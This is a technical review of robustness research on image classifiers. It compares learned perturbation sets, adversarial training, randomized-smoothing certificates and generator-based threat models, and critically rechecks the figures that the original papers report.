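The difference between the tasks makes sense because four numbers describe a spatial change (an angle, a scale and two coordinates for position), while ℓ∞ noise changes all 784 pixels independently, leaving no pattern to compress. Wong and Kolter had to reduce the weight of the KL term to 0.01 to get reasonable noise samples, and the KL divergence was still about 600, compared with 22 for the spatial changes. A learned set works for changes with a simple underlying structure, which norm balls describe badly. It fails on unstructured noise, but a norm ball already describes that exactly.

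The spatial generator's decoder also contained five spatial transformers, which are network components that rotate, scale and shift an image according to a few computed numbers. Wong and Kolter used five because training with only one gave inconsistent results. The generator therefore had to learn how to control geometric changes but did not have to discover them from pixels, so the error of 0.11 may not carry over to changes that have no ready-made component.

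The lower rows of the table show how much data the method needs. With one fixed changed copy of each training digit, the closest-image error was 0.10, no worse than with an unlimited supply of fresh changes. The largest error found rose from 1.03 to 1.34, so the generator strayed further, but five copies per digit removed that difference. Few copies per digit suffice because the digits share the same kinds of change, and one copy of each of the 59,000 training digits still provides 59,000 different combinations of angle, scale and position. The result does not show that a generator could learn from a few dozen pairs in total.

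### Which images to pair

The CIFAR-10 perturbation set covers common image corruptions, which no simple formula describes. Hendrycks and Dietterich had published 15 such corruptions in 2019 to test classifiers on damaged images. Wong and Kolter left out the three types of random noise because these resemble ℓp changes. They used the other 12 (blurs, weather effects and digital distortions) at the highest severity, which gave 600,000 corrupted training images. Training the CVAE took 22 hours on one consumer graphics card.

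They compared three ways of forming the pairs: always using the clean photograph as x, drawing both images at random from the clean photograph and its corrupted copies, or drawing both at random from the corrupted copies alone. The last option is useful when no clean original exists.

| Pairing on CIFAR-10 | Latent radius | Closest image, from encoder | Closest image, after search | Random samples | Largest error found | KL divergence |
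|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original as x | 28 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.17 | 69 |
| Clean and corrupted mixed | 34 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.20 | 161 |
| Corrupted only | 28 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.17 | 183 |

Wong and Kolter recommend using the clean original whenever there is one, and describe every measure as substantially lower with that pairing. This holds for the KL divergence and for the encodings' median distance from the centre, which is 3.9 with clean originals and 10.8 with corrupted images only. The other advantages are smaller. After a search through the latent ball, the closest-image errors are 0.006 and 0.007, and the radius and the largest error are the same. A difference of 0.001 is too small to interpret, because the search starts from the encoder's answer and should never increase the error, yet the error in the top row rises from 0.005 to 0.006.

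The lighting photographs come from a collection by Murmann and colleagues of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, none of which counts as the clean original. Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of photographs of the same scene and measured an approximation error of 0.006 on held-out scenes, about the same as on CIFAR-10. They then adapted the generator to images with 16 times as many pixels. The set still contained close matches for the real photographs, with the approximation error rising only to 0.009, but it also contained images much further from them, with the largest error they found rising from 0.13 to 0.33.

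## 2020 to 2021: training and certifying classifiers on learned sets

A learned perturbation set is a ball of latent vectors passed through a generator, so attacks and defences built for ℓ2 balls of pixels work on it with few changes. Wong and Kolter used their learned sets to train classifiers adversarially, to supply extra training images, and to certify classifiers by randomized smoothing. They ran these experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on scenes photographed under different lighting.

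### Attacking through the generator

The classifier h and the generator g together form a longer neural network, h(g(z, x)), whose input is the latent vector z. PGD starts at the centre of the latent ball, z = 0, or at a random point inside it. Each step backpropagates through both networks to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, then moves z a fixed distance along that gradient. If z is then longer than ε, PGD shrinks it to length ε. The attacked image is g(z, x) for the final z.

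Locus Lab (2020) demonstrates the attack on its picture of a frog. After seven steps of length 0.2, the picture looks blurred and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels the frog a cat. Seven such steps move z at most 1.4 from the centre of a ball of radius 11, so the attack fooled the classifier using no more than 13% of the allowed radius.

Adversarial training feeds these attacked images to the classifier as it learns. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter attacked each training image with seven steps of length 5.6 inside the full ball of radius 28. Training the classifier took 28 hours on one graphics card, longer than training the generator.

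CVAE data augmentation takes less computation because it skips the search. It draws a random latent vector from a Gaussian cut off at the radius and trains the classifier on the image the generator produces from it. Wong and Kolter compared both methods with plain data augmentation, which trains on the real corrupted photographs without a generator.

### Corrupted photographs

Wong and Kolter trained the generator on 12 corruptions and held out three others for testing, one from each category: Gaussian blur, spatter, and a change in colour saturation. They ran 50-step attacks on the classifiers at latent radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the encodings of real corrupted photographs.

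| Accuracy (%) | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 held-out corruptions | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Plain augmentation | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| CVAE augmentation | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
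| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

In the paper's text, plain augmentation has an accuracy of 17.8% at radius 3.9, but that is the figure for radius 10.2. The paper's table and the one Locus Lab published both list 37.2% at radius 3.9. The advantage of adversarial training at that radius is therefore 29 percentage points, not the 48 implied by the incorrect figure.

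The generator improved results on unattacked images. Plain augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, while the two methods that used the generator lowered it by less than one. They also beat plain augmentation by nearly 3 points on the real corrupted test photographs and by nearly 5 on the held-out corruptions. Locus Lab contrasts this with ℓp adversarial training, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Tuning does not explain the gain, because Wong and Kolter chose the learning rate that suited plain augmentation and kept it for the other methods. A more likely reason is that the generator produces more varied images, including blends such as a picture partway between fog and blur, whereas the real training set has 12 fixed corruptions at a single severity.

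The search for worst cases seems to have contributed nothing to these gains. Without an attack, CVAE augmentation and adversarial training differ by at most 0.3 points in any column, which is too little to interpret. The held-out test is also fairly easy, since Gaussian blur resembles the defocus blur in the training data. On that test, AugMix, which mixes generic image edits and uses no corrupted photographs, came within about 2 points of plain augmentation.

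Under attack, adversarial training did best at every radius, and at radius 10.2 it was 12 points ahead of CVAE augmentation. But the same generator produces both the attacks and the training images. If its fog has a particular flaw, a network trained on that fog can learn to handle the flaw and will then score well against attacks that share it. The 55.6% accuracy under attack therefore measures robustness to this generator's images, not to real fog or snow. On the real corrupted photographs, adversarial training had no advantage, scoring 90.3% against 90.5% for CVAE augmentation.

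The bottom two rows of the table raise a further doubt about what the attack measures. Those networks were trained against small pixel changes and had never seen a corrupted photograph. They scored at least 13 points below plain augmentation on the real corruptions, yet beat it at every attacked radius. If the latent attack worked mainly by finding bad weather and heavy blur, plain augmentation should have scored higher. Its lower accuracy suggests that the attack also exploits fine pixel patterns that the generator can make, which ℓp training protects against. Wong and Kolter include these rows for curious readers but warn that the comparison is not fair, because the networks were built for other threat models and had different data.

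One could measure worst-case robustness to the real corruptions without a generator, by counting the photographs that a network classifies correctly under all 12. An average accuracy of 90.3% is a poor guide to that number. A network that misclassified every photograph under one corruption but almost none under the other 11 could have an average accuracy of about 90% and a worst-case accuracy of zero.

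A stronger attack could lower the robust accuracies measured under attack, as happened with the Wasserstein defences. The table also stops at a radius of 10.2, which leaves out a quarter of the real corrupted photographs.

### Changing the light

The lighting experiment uses material segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel with the material it shows, such as fabric, plastic or wood. Wong and Kolter tested on 30 scenes held out of training and used small versions of the photographs, 125 × 187 pixels, to limit computation. Half of the encodings lie within 7.35 of the centre and three-quarters within 8.81; the full radius is 17.

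| Pixels labelled correctly (%) | Real lighting changes | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 8.81 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained under one fixed lighting | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Plain augmentation with all lightings | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| CVAE augmentation | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

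Wong and Kolter emphasize the last column, where adversarial training raises accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4%. But at that radius shadows begin to hide the objects, so some of the errors may not be real mistakes. The gains of 1.4 points at radius 7.35 and 2.3 points at 8.81 are weak evidence because there are only 30 test scenes.

Here the generator did not improve ordinary accuracy. Plain augmentation did best on real lighting changes, beating adversarial training by 3.5 points and CVAE augmentation by 3.7. In their ICLR abstract, Wong and Kolter describe their models as robust "while improving generalization on non-adversarial data". Compared with plain augmentation, this holds for the corruption experiment but not for this one. Possibly the 25 real lightings per scene already cover the variation well, so the generator adds errors but little new variety.

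These photographs would also allow a direct check on the figures measured under attack. They show each scene under 25 real lightings, so one could score each pixel by the worst of its 25 predictions and compare the methods without a generator.

### The reach of the latent certificate

Wong and Kolter also tried to certify classifiers on the learned sets, using the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the latent vector z instead of the pixels, trained the base classifier on the generated images g(z, x), and took its most frequent prediction on such images as the label. If p is the lower confidence bound on how often the base classifier predicts that label, the certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p), but it measures distance between latent vectors.

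The theorem holds for any function from the noisy latent vector to the label, so the generator can be arbitrarily complex. The certificate guarantees that the same label wins the vote when the centre of the noise moves from zero to any latent vector within the certified radius. Locus Lab shows the calculation on the frog with an ordinary classifier that had not been trained on noisy latent vectors. With σ = 0.01 and 500 votes, the lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote was 52%, and the certified radius was about 0.0005.

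For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used 10,000 votes and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. As with pixel noise, the number of votes limits the certified radius. When the vote is unanimous, the lower bound on the winning class's share is the value p at which a unanimous vote would have probability 0.001. Solving p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001 gives p = 0.99931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is about 3.2, no image can have a certified radius above about 3.2σ.

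Their noise levels of 0.84, 1.22 and 3.19 follow from this ceiling. Multiplying them by 3.2 gives 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the three radii of the attack experiment.

| Noise σ | Highest possible radius | Clean accuracy (%) | 12 corruptions (%) | 3 held-out corruptions (%) | Certified at 2.7 (%) | Certified at 3.9 (%) | Certified at 10.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 2.7 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
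| 1.22 | 3.9 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 10.2 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 (doubtful) | 39.4 | 0 |

Three of the zeros were inevitable because the radius exceeds the largest that can be certified at that noise level. The zero at radius 10.2 for σ = 3.19 reflects the classifier's performance. A certificate was possible there, but only with a unanimous vote, since a single dissenting vote in 10,000 lowers the certified radius to about 9.9. No photograph received a unanimous vote for the right label at σ = 3.19, compared with 15.3% at σ = 1.22 and 34.7% at σ = 0.84.

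Wong and Kolter suggest that the certification procedure may be at fault. They give the length of the random latent vectors as about 23, far beyond the 75th percentile of real encodings and close to the boundary of the set at 28. The suggestion is sensible, but the figure of 23 appears to be wrong. The latent space has 512 dimensions, and a vector of 512 independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ has a length close to σ√512, or 22.6σ. This is about 23 when σ = 1, but about 72 when σ = 3.19, which is more than two and a half times the radius of the set.

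At that noise level, nearly all the votes come from images outside the learned set. The decoder has probably never processed such latent vectors. In training it received the encoder's noisy vectors, whose typical length was probably close to 23. The certificate is still valid, because the theorem holds for any images, but votes on such strange images are very unlikely to be unanimous. More samples would help a little. With 100,000 votes, a photograph could have about 40 dissenting votes and still reach a radius of 10.2.

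The 86.7% in the bottom row is also suspect. It equals the same network's clean accuracy, so every clean photograph the network classified correctly would have to be certified at 2.7. With this noise, a certificate at 2.7 requires a winning share of at least 80%, and one at 3.9 requires 89%. For both entries to be right, every correctly classified photograph would need a share of at least 80%, and more than half of them would have to fall between 80% and 89%. The figure was more likely copied by mistake from the clean-accuracy column. The certified-accuracy curve that accompanies the table is a safer guide to the value at 2.7.

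The best undisputed result at the median radius of 3.9 is then 39.4%, compared with 66.1% for the adversarially trained network under attack. Wong and Kolter interpret certificates of this size as meaningful guarantees against particular corruptions, such as defocus blur and JPEG compression. The set contains most of these corruptions at radius 3.9, but the certificate covers only the generator's approximations of them.

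The lighting certificate has the same features, but more extreme. With σ = 6.90, Wong and Kolter give a highest possible radius of 17, which matches 1,000 votes per pixel at the same confidence. The latent space has 256 dimensions, so the noise has a typical length of about 110, more than six times the radius of the set. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 37.2% for ordinary training under one fixed lighting. It had certificates at radius 7.35 for 12.4% of all pixels, or about 40% of its correct predictions. Locus Lab incorrectly describes this as 12% of the correct predictions.

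### An image that arrives already changed

The smoothed classifier generates its noisy copies from the original image x. Someone testing a model has x, but a camera on a foggy road captures only the foggy image. Wong and Kolter do not discuss this case; this argument is an inference from their definitions.

Let the foggy picture be x′ = g(δ, x), where δ is shorter than the certified radius, and let z be the random noise. The certificate guarantees that a vote over the images g(z + δ, x) has the same winner as a vote over the images g(z, x). The generator makes both groups of images from the original. A deployed system has to start from the picture it received, so it votes over g(z, g(δ, x)). The certificate carries over to that vote if

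g(z, g(δ, x)) = g(z + δ, x)

for every z, or at least if the two sides have the same distribution when z is random. In other words, changing an image by δ and then by z must give the same result as changing it once by z + δ.

Ordinary randomized smoothing satisfies this condition exactly. Its changes are additions, so both sides equal x + δ + z, and a system that adds noise to an attacked image votes on the same images that the theorem describes. The noise on flows between pixels that Levine and Feizi used for the Wasserstein ball also satisfies the condition, because flows can be added. So does a horizontal shift in an image that wraps around at its edges, since a shift of two pixels followed by a shift of three is a shift of five.

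Most of the changes in the learned sets cannot satisfy this condition. If z = −δ, the condition requires the second change to undo the first. Gaussian blurs add when their variances are positive, so a blur of variance 2 followed by one of variance 3 is a blur of variance 5. But smoothing noise is negative as often as it is positive, and a blur of variance −2 would have to restore lost detail. Pixelation and JPEG compression also destroy information. The condition further implies that the order of two changes does not matter, since z + δ = δ + z. But adding fog to a pixelated picture gives smooth fog over coarse blocks, while pixelating a foggy picture turns the fog into blocks as well. Later smoothing methods designed for particular transformations, such as rotations, explicitly require a property of this kind.

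Training also does not push a learned generator to satisfy the condition, because it never applies the generator twice. With the pairing that Wong and Kolter recommend, the generator received only clean photographs as x. It was not trained on foggy photographs in that position, and the prior network would compute a new centre and scale for the latent ball from the fog. The lighting generator was trained on random pairs, so it can at least take a photograph under any lighting as x, but nothing makes its changes add up either.

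The condition does not have to hold exactly. If the winning label has a share p of the votes at the original, its share after a shift of δ in the latent space is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). With p = 0.99, that is 91% when ‖δ‖ = σ and 63% when ‖δ‖ = 2σ. If the label's share in the deployed system's vote is at most τ below this bound, the label keeps its majority for τ below 0.41 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. One could estimate τ on test photographs, but a certificate would need a proven limit on τ for every δ in the ball, which requires a proof about the generator.

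A system that kept the original alongside the changed picture could run the certified procedure as designed. It could also just classify the original.

The certificate may not cover the clean photograph, because a learned set, unlike a norm ball, may contain no close copy of the original image. With the recommended pairing, the generator learns to produce 12 corrupted versions of x but never x itself. Wong and Kolter hint at this when they suggest that the set trained on mixed pairs needs a larger radius because its generator must also reproduce the originals.

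Adversarial training avoids the problem of the missing original because the trained network h takes a single image. Only the attacker's calculation uses x, so h works the same way on a foggy picture from a camera. A certificate can share this advantage if it applies to h directly. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* verifies a network this way on the outputs of a learned generator. The proof covers every image g(z, x) in the set, and the deployed network needs neither the original nor the generator.

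## 2019 to 2026: other ways to draw the boundary

Wong and Kolter's method needs photographs of the same scene before and after a change, and its certificates may not cover a picture that has already been changed. Other researchers drew the boundary in ways that avoid one or both problems. The simplest proposal was to use several norm balls together.

### Several norm balls at once

A defender who does not know which norm an attacker will use can defend against the union of several norm balls, S(x) = S₁(x) ∪ S₂(x) ∪ …. The attacker may then choose the most harmful ball for each image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied how much robustness a model loses when it must defend against several perturbation types at once.

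Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can withstand two kinds of attack at once. Each example in their toy problem has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals y, and many weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean of ηy. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η cannot flip it, but can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. A positive example after the ℓ∞ attack then has the same distribution as a negative example after the ℓ1 attack, because in both the strong feature is usually +1 and the weak features have mean −η. No classifier can tell the two apart, so every classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least one half, no better than a constant guess. They proved nearly the same result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts.

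The conflict is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained separately against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks kept 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy under the attack they were trained against, and the best single network kept 61.1% when the attacker could choose between the two. On MNIST, the separate networks kept 91.1% (ℓ∞), 78.5% (ℓ1) and 71.8% (ℓ2), but the best joint network kept 52.4%.

Part of the MNIST problem came from gradient masking, in which a network still makes errors but its gradients no longer help an attack find them. The ℓ∞-trained network had learned filters that output zero for any pixel darker than a threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push one dark pixel past the threshold. Gradient-free attacks found such changes, but PGD missed them because the gradient is zero below the threshold. The jointly trained networks learned the same kind of filter.

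A union also leaves out attacks that mix perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use part of the budget for a rotation and shift and the rest for ℓ∞ noise, which lowered the joint network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, mixing these two kinds of noise does no more damage than the stronger attack alone, and neural networks are often close to linear near a data point.

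### Choosing the norm at every step

Tramèr and Boneh had trained their joint networks by running a separate PGD attack in each ball, then training either on the most damaging result ("max") or on all of them ("avg"). Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single one, multi steepest descent:

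1. Start from the unchanged image and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Take one trial step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.
3. Project each trial image onto the ball for its own norm.
4. Keep the trial image with the highest loss and repeat from there.

The attack can therefore take an ℓ1 step, then an ℓ∞ step, and still end inside one of the balls. Separate PGD runs can't combine steps this way because each is limited to one ball.

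Maini and colleagues tested their networks with a wide range of attacks, some of which use no gradients, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 were 0.3, 2.0 and 10 on MNIST and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, unchanged (%) | MNIST, all attacks (%) | CIFAR-10, unchanged (%) | CIFAR-10, all attacks (%) |
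|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1 | 3.7 | 83.3 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 99.2 | 0.4 | 90.2 | 27.5 |
| "Max" | 98.6 | 42.1 | 81.0 | 34.9 |
| "Avg" | 99.1 | 34.9 | 84.6 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 98.3 | 58.4 | 81.1 | 47.0 |

The gain on MNIST is probably smaller than the 16 points in the table. Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% for their "max" network at the same three radii, 10 points above the version Maini's group trained. The gap may be due partly to different attacks and partly to tuning, since "max" training was unreliable. It passed 40% in only a tenth of the configurations Maini's group tried, whereas multi steepest descent passed 50% in about 40% of them.

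On CIFAR-10, the network classified 48.0% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks alone and 47.0% under all attacks, so the other attacks caused few additional errors. The method provides no certificate, and a defender still has to specify the balls in advance.

### Distance between features

A single distance that matched human vision would make the list unnecessary. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to defend against every change too small for a person to notice. No formula describes those changes, so they approximated them with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network processes two images.

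To compute it, feed an image into a trained network and record the outputs of its layers. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of outputs to length 1, then divide by the square root of the number of positions so that large layers do not dominate. Joining all these numbers gives a long vector φ(x), and the perturbation set is

S(x) = {x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε}.

This is an ℓ2 ball of features instead of pixels. Laidlaw's group built two attacks for it. One adapts PGD: it estimates how the features respond to small pixel changes, takes the step that raises the loss fastest for a given change in features, and projects back approximately. The stronger one, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, drops the strict limit while it searches and maximizes

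loss − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε),

adjusting the penalty λ until the result lies inside the set.

They also checked the distance against human judgement. Online workers saw two images for a second each and said whether they were the same. Across 14,000 answers, the share of "different" answers for an attack correlated with its average LPIPS distance (r = 0.94). Because this result concerns averages, it does not show that every image within a given radius looks unchanged.

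In the table below, the "narrow" attacks are ℓ∞, ℓ2, smooth warping and recolouring. For ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they also include an attack on JPEG coefficients. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all of them. Perceptual training used none of these attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged (%) | CIFAR-10, narrow attacks (%) | CIFAR-10, perceptual attack (%) | ImageNet-100, unchanged (%) | ImageNet-100, narrow attacks (%) | ImageNet-100, perceptual attack (%) |
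|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Worst of the narrow attacks | 84.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 | not run | not run | not run |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 | 72.6 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 | 75.7 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Laidlaw and colleagues emphasize that perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy on ImageNet-100, more than double the next best result of 12.3%. But they did not test the strongest alternative, training on the worst of the narrow attacks, on that dataset because it took too much computation. On CIFAR-10, where they tested both, the alternative came within half a point of perceptual training with the network's own features. Using a separate network for the features (AlexNet, an early image classifier) added 6 points but lowered accuracy on unchanged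 images by 11. Perceptual training took a quarter of the alternative's time and needed no list of attacks, which may matter more than the small difference in accuracy.

The biggest problem for the approach, shown in the last column for each dataset, is that the networks gained almost no protection against the set they were trained on, though they gained some against narrow attacks. The set also has no certificate, and its definition depends on a network. When that network is the classifier being trained, S(x) changes with the weights.

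The aim is also limited to changes that nobody could notice, so Laidlaw's group deliberately leaves out stickers and other visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues had found no compelling example of a real attacker for only one kind of change, the unnoticeable kind. Later benchmarks tested how well this kind of training protects against attacks it did not use.

### Generators that need no pairs

Visible changes such as snow and darkness call for a generator, but photographs of the same street sign on a clear day and in a blizzard are hard to collect. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, needed only a collection of clear images and a collection of snowy ones, with no labels and no matching scenes. Their set is

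S(x) = {G(x, δ) : δ in Δ},

where G is a generator and δ is a short code, in most of their experiments eight numbers between 0 and 1. An ordinary norm ball is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ.

They trained G with MUNIT, an existing method for translating images from one style to another. MUNIT represents each image's content and style separately. It learns to combine the content of a clear photograph with varying snowy styles, while a second network is trained to distinguish the results from real snowy photographs. After training, the distribution of G(x, δ) over clear images x and random codes δ should match that of the snowy images.

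Robey's group tried three ways of training a classifier on the set: draw several random codes and keep the most damaging, search for a damaging code with gradient steps, or draw random codes and train on all the resulting images. Neither of the first two was clearly better than the third. When the brightness of street signs shifted, gradient search scored 64.8% and training on all the random draws scored 48.3%, but on a similar shift in house numbers, they scored 52.2% and 69.5%. Keeping the most damaging draw scored within 2.5 points of training on all the draws on all seven shifts in that comparison. This may be because its published pseudocode compares draws by their total loss over a batch of images instead of image by image. Totals over many images vary little, so the "worst" draw is nearly a random one.

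The most persuasive experiment trained on mild weather and tested on severe weather. The generator learned from images of street signs with no snow and with light snow, and the classifier then trained on labelled images without snow. In the heaviest snow it scored 70.7%, compared with 60.9% for an ordinary classifier whose labelled training images also included light snow. For haze the scores were 70.1% and 47.5%.

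A comparison on ImageNet is less reliable. The generator learned each corruption from ten classes, and the classifier used it on 50 others. Compared with ordinary training, using the generator raised accuracy from 20.9% to 31.1% on snowy images and from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightened images. AugMix, a rival method, scored about 1% or less on three of the five corruptions. Guessing among 50 classes would score 2%, so that baseline was probably faulty. On the other two corruptions, AugMix beat the generator on fog (29.1% against 24.6%) but did worse on frost (29.5% against 36.0%).

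These figures are all average accuracies on changed photographs. Robey's group did not measure accuracy under a worst-case search, and their method provides no certificate. They acknowledge that a learned generator is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions. In their tests, classifiers became more accurate as the generator trained for longer, so errors in the generator affect the classifier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a long 2025 work on robust training, reprints the study in its treatment of distribution shifts.

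### Splitting the latent vector

Even two collections are unnecessary if one generator already separates what matters for the label from what does not. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, used StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. Its latent vector has coarse parts, which control features such as pose, and fine parts, which mainly control colour. If the label depends only on the coarse part c, the fine part f can vary freely:

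S(x) = {g(c, f′) : f′ any permitted fine part}, where x = g(c, f).

To attack a photograph, the method first searches for a latent vector that reproduces it. It then draws up to five random fine parts, improves each with gradient steps, and stops when the classifier makes a mistake.

On a collection of celebrity photographs, training on these attacks raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.2% to 92.3%, removing about a fifth of its errors. Training with random fine parts instead gave 90.4%. Adversarial training in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255 raised accuracy to 91.1%, so part of the gain did not require a generator.

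The experiments also show that searching for the worst case helps when some changes are rare in the generator's training data. Gowal and colleagues coloured MNIST digits red, green or blue and trained a linear classifier with help from the generator. When the generator had learned from equal numbers of each colour, the classifier scored 88.6% with random drawing and 85.1% with the worst-case search. When 99.9% of the generator's training digits were red, the classifier scored 53.6% with random drawing and 85.0% with the search. Random draws from that generator are almost always red, but a search can find the rare green digit that the classifier gets wrong. This may explain why the search added little for Robey's group and for Wong and Kolter, whose generators had seen many examples of each change.

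The three approaches need different data, and the data determine how well anyone can check the resulting set.

| | Images for training the generator | What decides which changes are allowed | Check on missing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | Changed and unchanged images of the same scene | The choice of pairs | Distance to real changed images in held-out pairs |
| Robey and colleagues | Two unmatched collections, with and without the change | The differences between the collections | Indirect, through accuracy on real changed images |
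| Gowal and colleagues | One collection | The choice of latent parts that may vary | Indirect, through accuracy on test images |

Unmatched collections are easier to gather than pairs, but a generator trained on them may learn to change what an image shows. Suppose stop signs make up 10% of the clear images and 30% of the snowy ones. A generator that matched the snowy distribution perfectly would have to turn some other signs into stop signs. MUNIT's separate content part discourages this but doesn't rule it out, and because the images have no labels, nobody would see the mismatch in advance. Pairs avoid the problem because each snowy image shows the same sign as its clear partner.

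Gowal's method can fail if it wrongly separates the variations that should affect the label from those that should not. For example, the colour of a face is irrelevant to whether the person is smiling, but it matters to whether they are wearing lipstick. Gowal's group concede that finding a suitable split is rarely possible, because people do not always know which variations should affect the label.

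### Proofs for named transformations

None of these generators comes with a proof. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended randomized smoothing from added noise to changes that have a formula. Its perturbation set is {φ(x, α) : α in A}, where φ is a known transformation, such as a blur, and α is its strength. The smoothed classifier applies φ with random strengths to the image it receives and takes a majority vote, much as Wasserstein smoothing does with random flows.

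The method works most directly when applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with another strength:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ).

Li's group call such transformations resolvable. Their examples include changes in brightness and contrast, shifts, and Gaussian blur. The condition makes it possible to handle an image that has already been changed. If an attacker blurs a picture and the system blurs it again at random, each result is equivalent to a single blur of the original, so the attack changes only the distribution of blur strengths behind the votes.

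Blur also shows why the noise has to suit the transformation. Since a blur cannot have a negative strength, Li and colleagues draw the strength from an exponential distribution instead of a Gaussian. Let the strength be the variance of the blur, so that successive blurs add, and let the random variance have mean m. An attacker who adds a blur of variance α moves the whole distribution up by α. If the winning label had a share p of the votes, the share for all other labels can grow from 1 − p to at most (1 − p) · exp(α/m). The winner keeps its majority as long as

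α < m · log(1/(2(1 − p))).

With m = 4 and p = 0.99, this certifies every blur up to a variance of 15.6 (a standard deviation of about 4 pixels).

Rotation fails the condition because rotating a digital image requires estimating values between pixels, and a second rotation makes new estimates from values that are already approximate. For rotation and scaling, the method samples many angles or sizes and bounds the ℓ2 distance the image can move between neighbouring samples. It then certifies an ℓ2 ball around each sample that is large enough to cover the gap. Together, these small balls cover the whole curve of rotated images, so the method can use norm-ball certificates to prove robustness under a more natural threat model.

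Li's group certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet against all rotations up to 30° in either direction, which they describe as part of the first non-trivial certification of such transformations at that scale. Engstrom and colleagues had reached 56% on ImageNet against a grid of rotations and small shifts, but testing on a grid does not guarantee accuracy at the angles between its points. Such certificates matter even for simple changes. Li's group report that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

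The approach works only for transformations that a formula can describe, and each one needs its own analysis. No short formula describes fog on a street, for example. The certificate also does not cover attacks that use a transformation the defender did not list.

### Proofs through a generator

A generator has a formula too, though a very long one, and verification software can analyse it together with the classifier. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, did this for straight lines in latent space. Take the latent vectors a and b of two pictures, for example the same object facing in two directions. The set contains every image on the path between them:

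S = {g(a + t(b − a)) : 0 ≤ t ≤ 1}.

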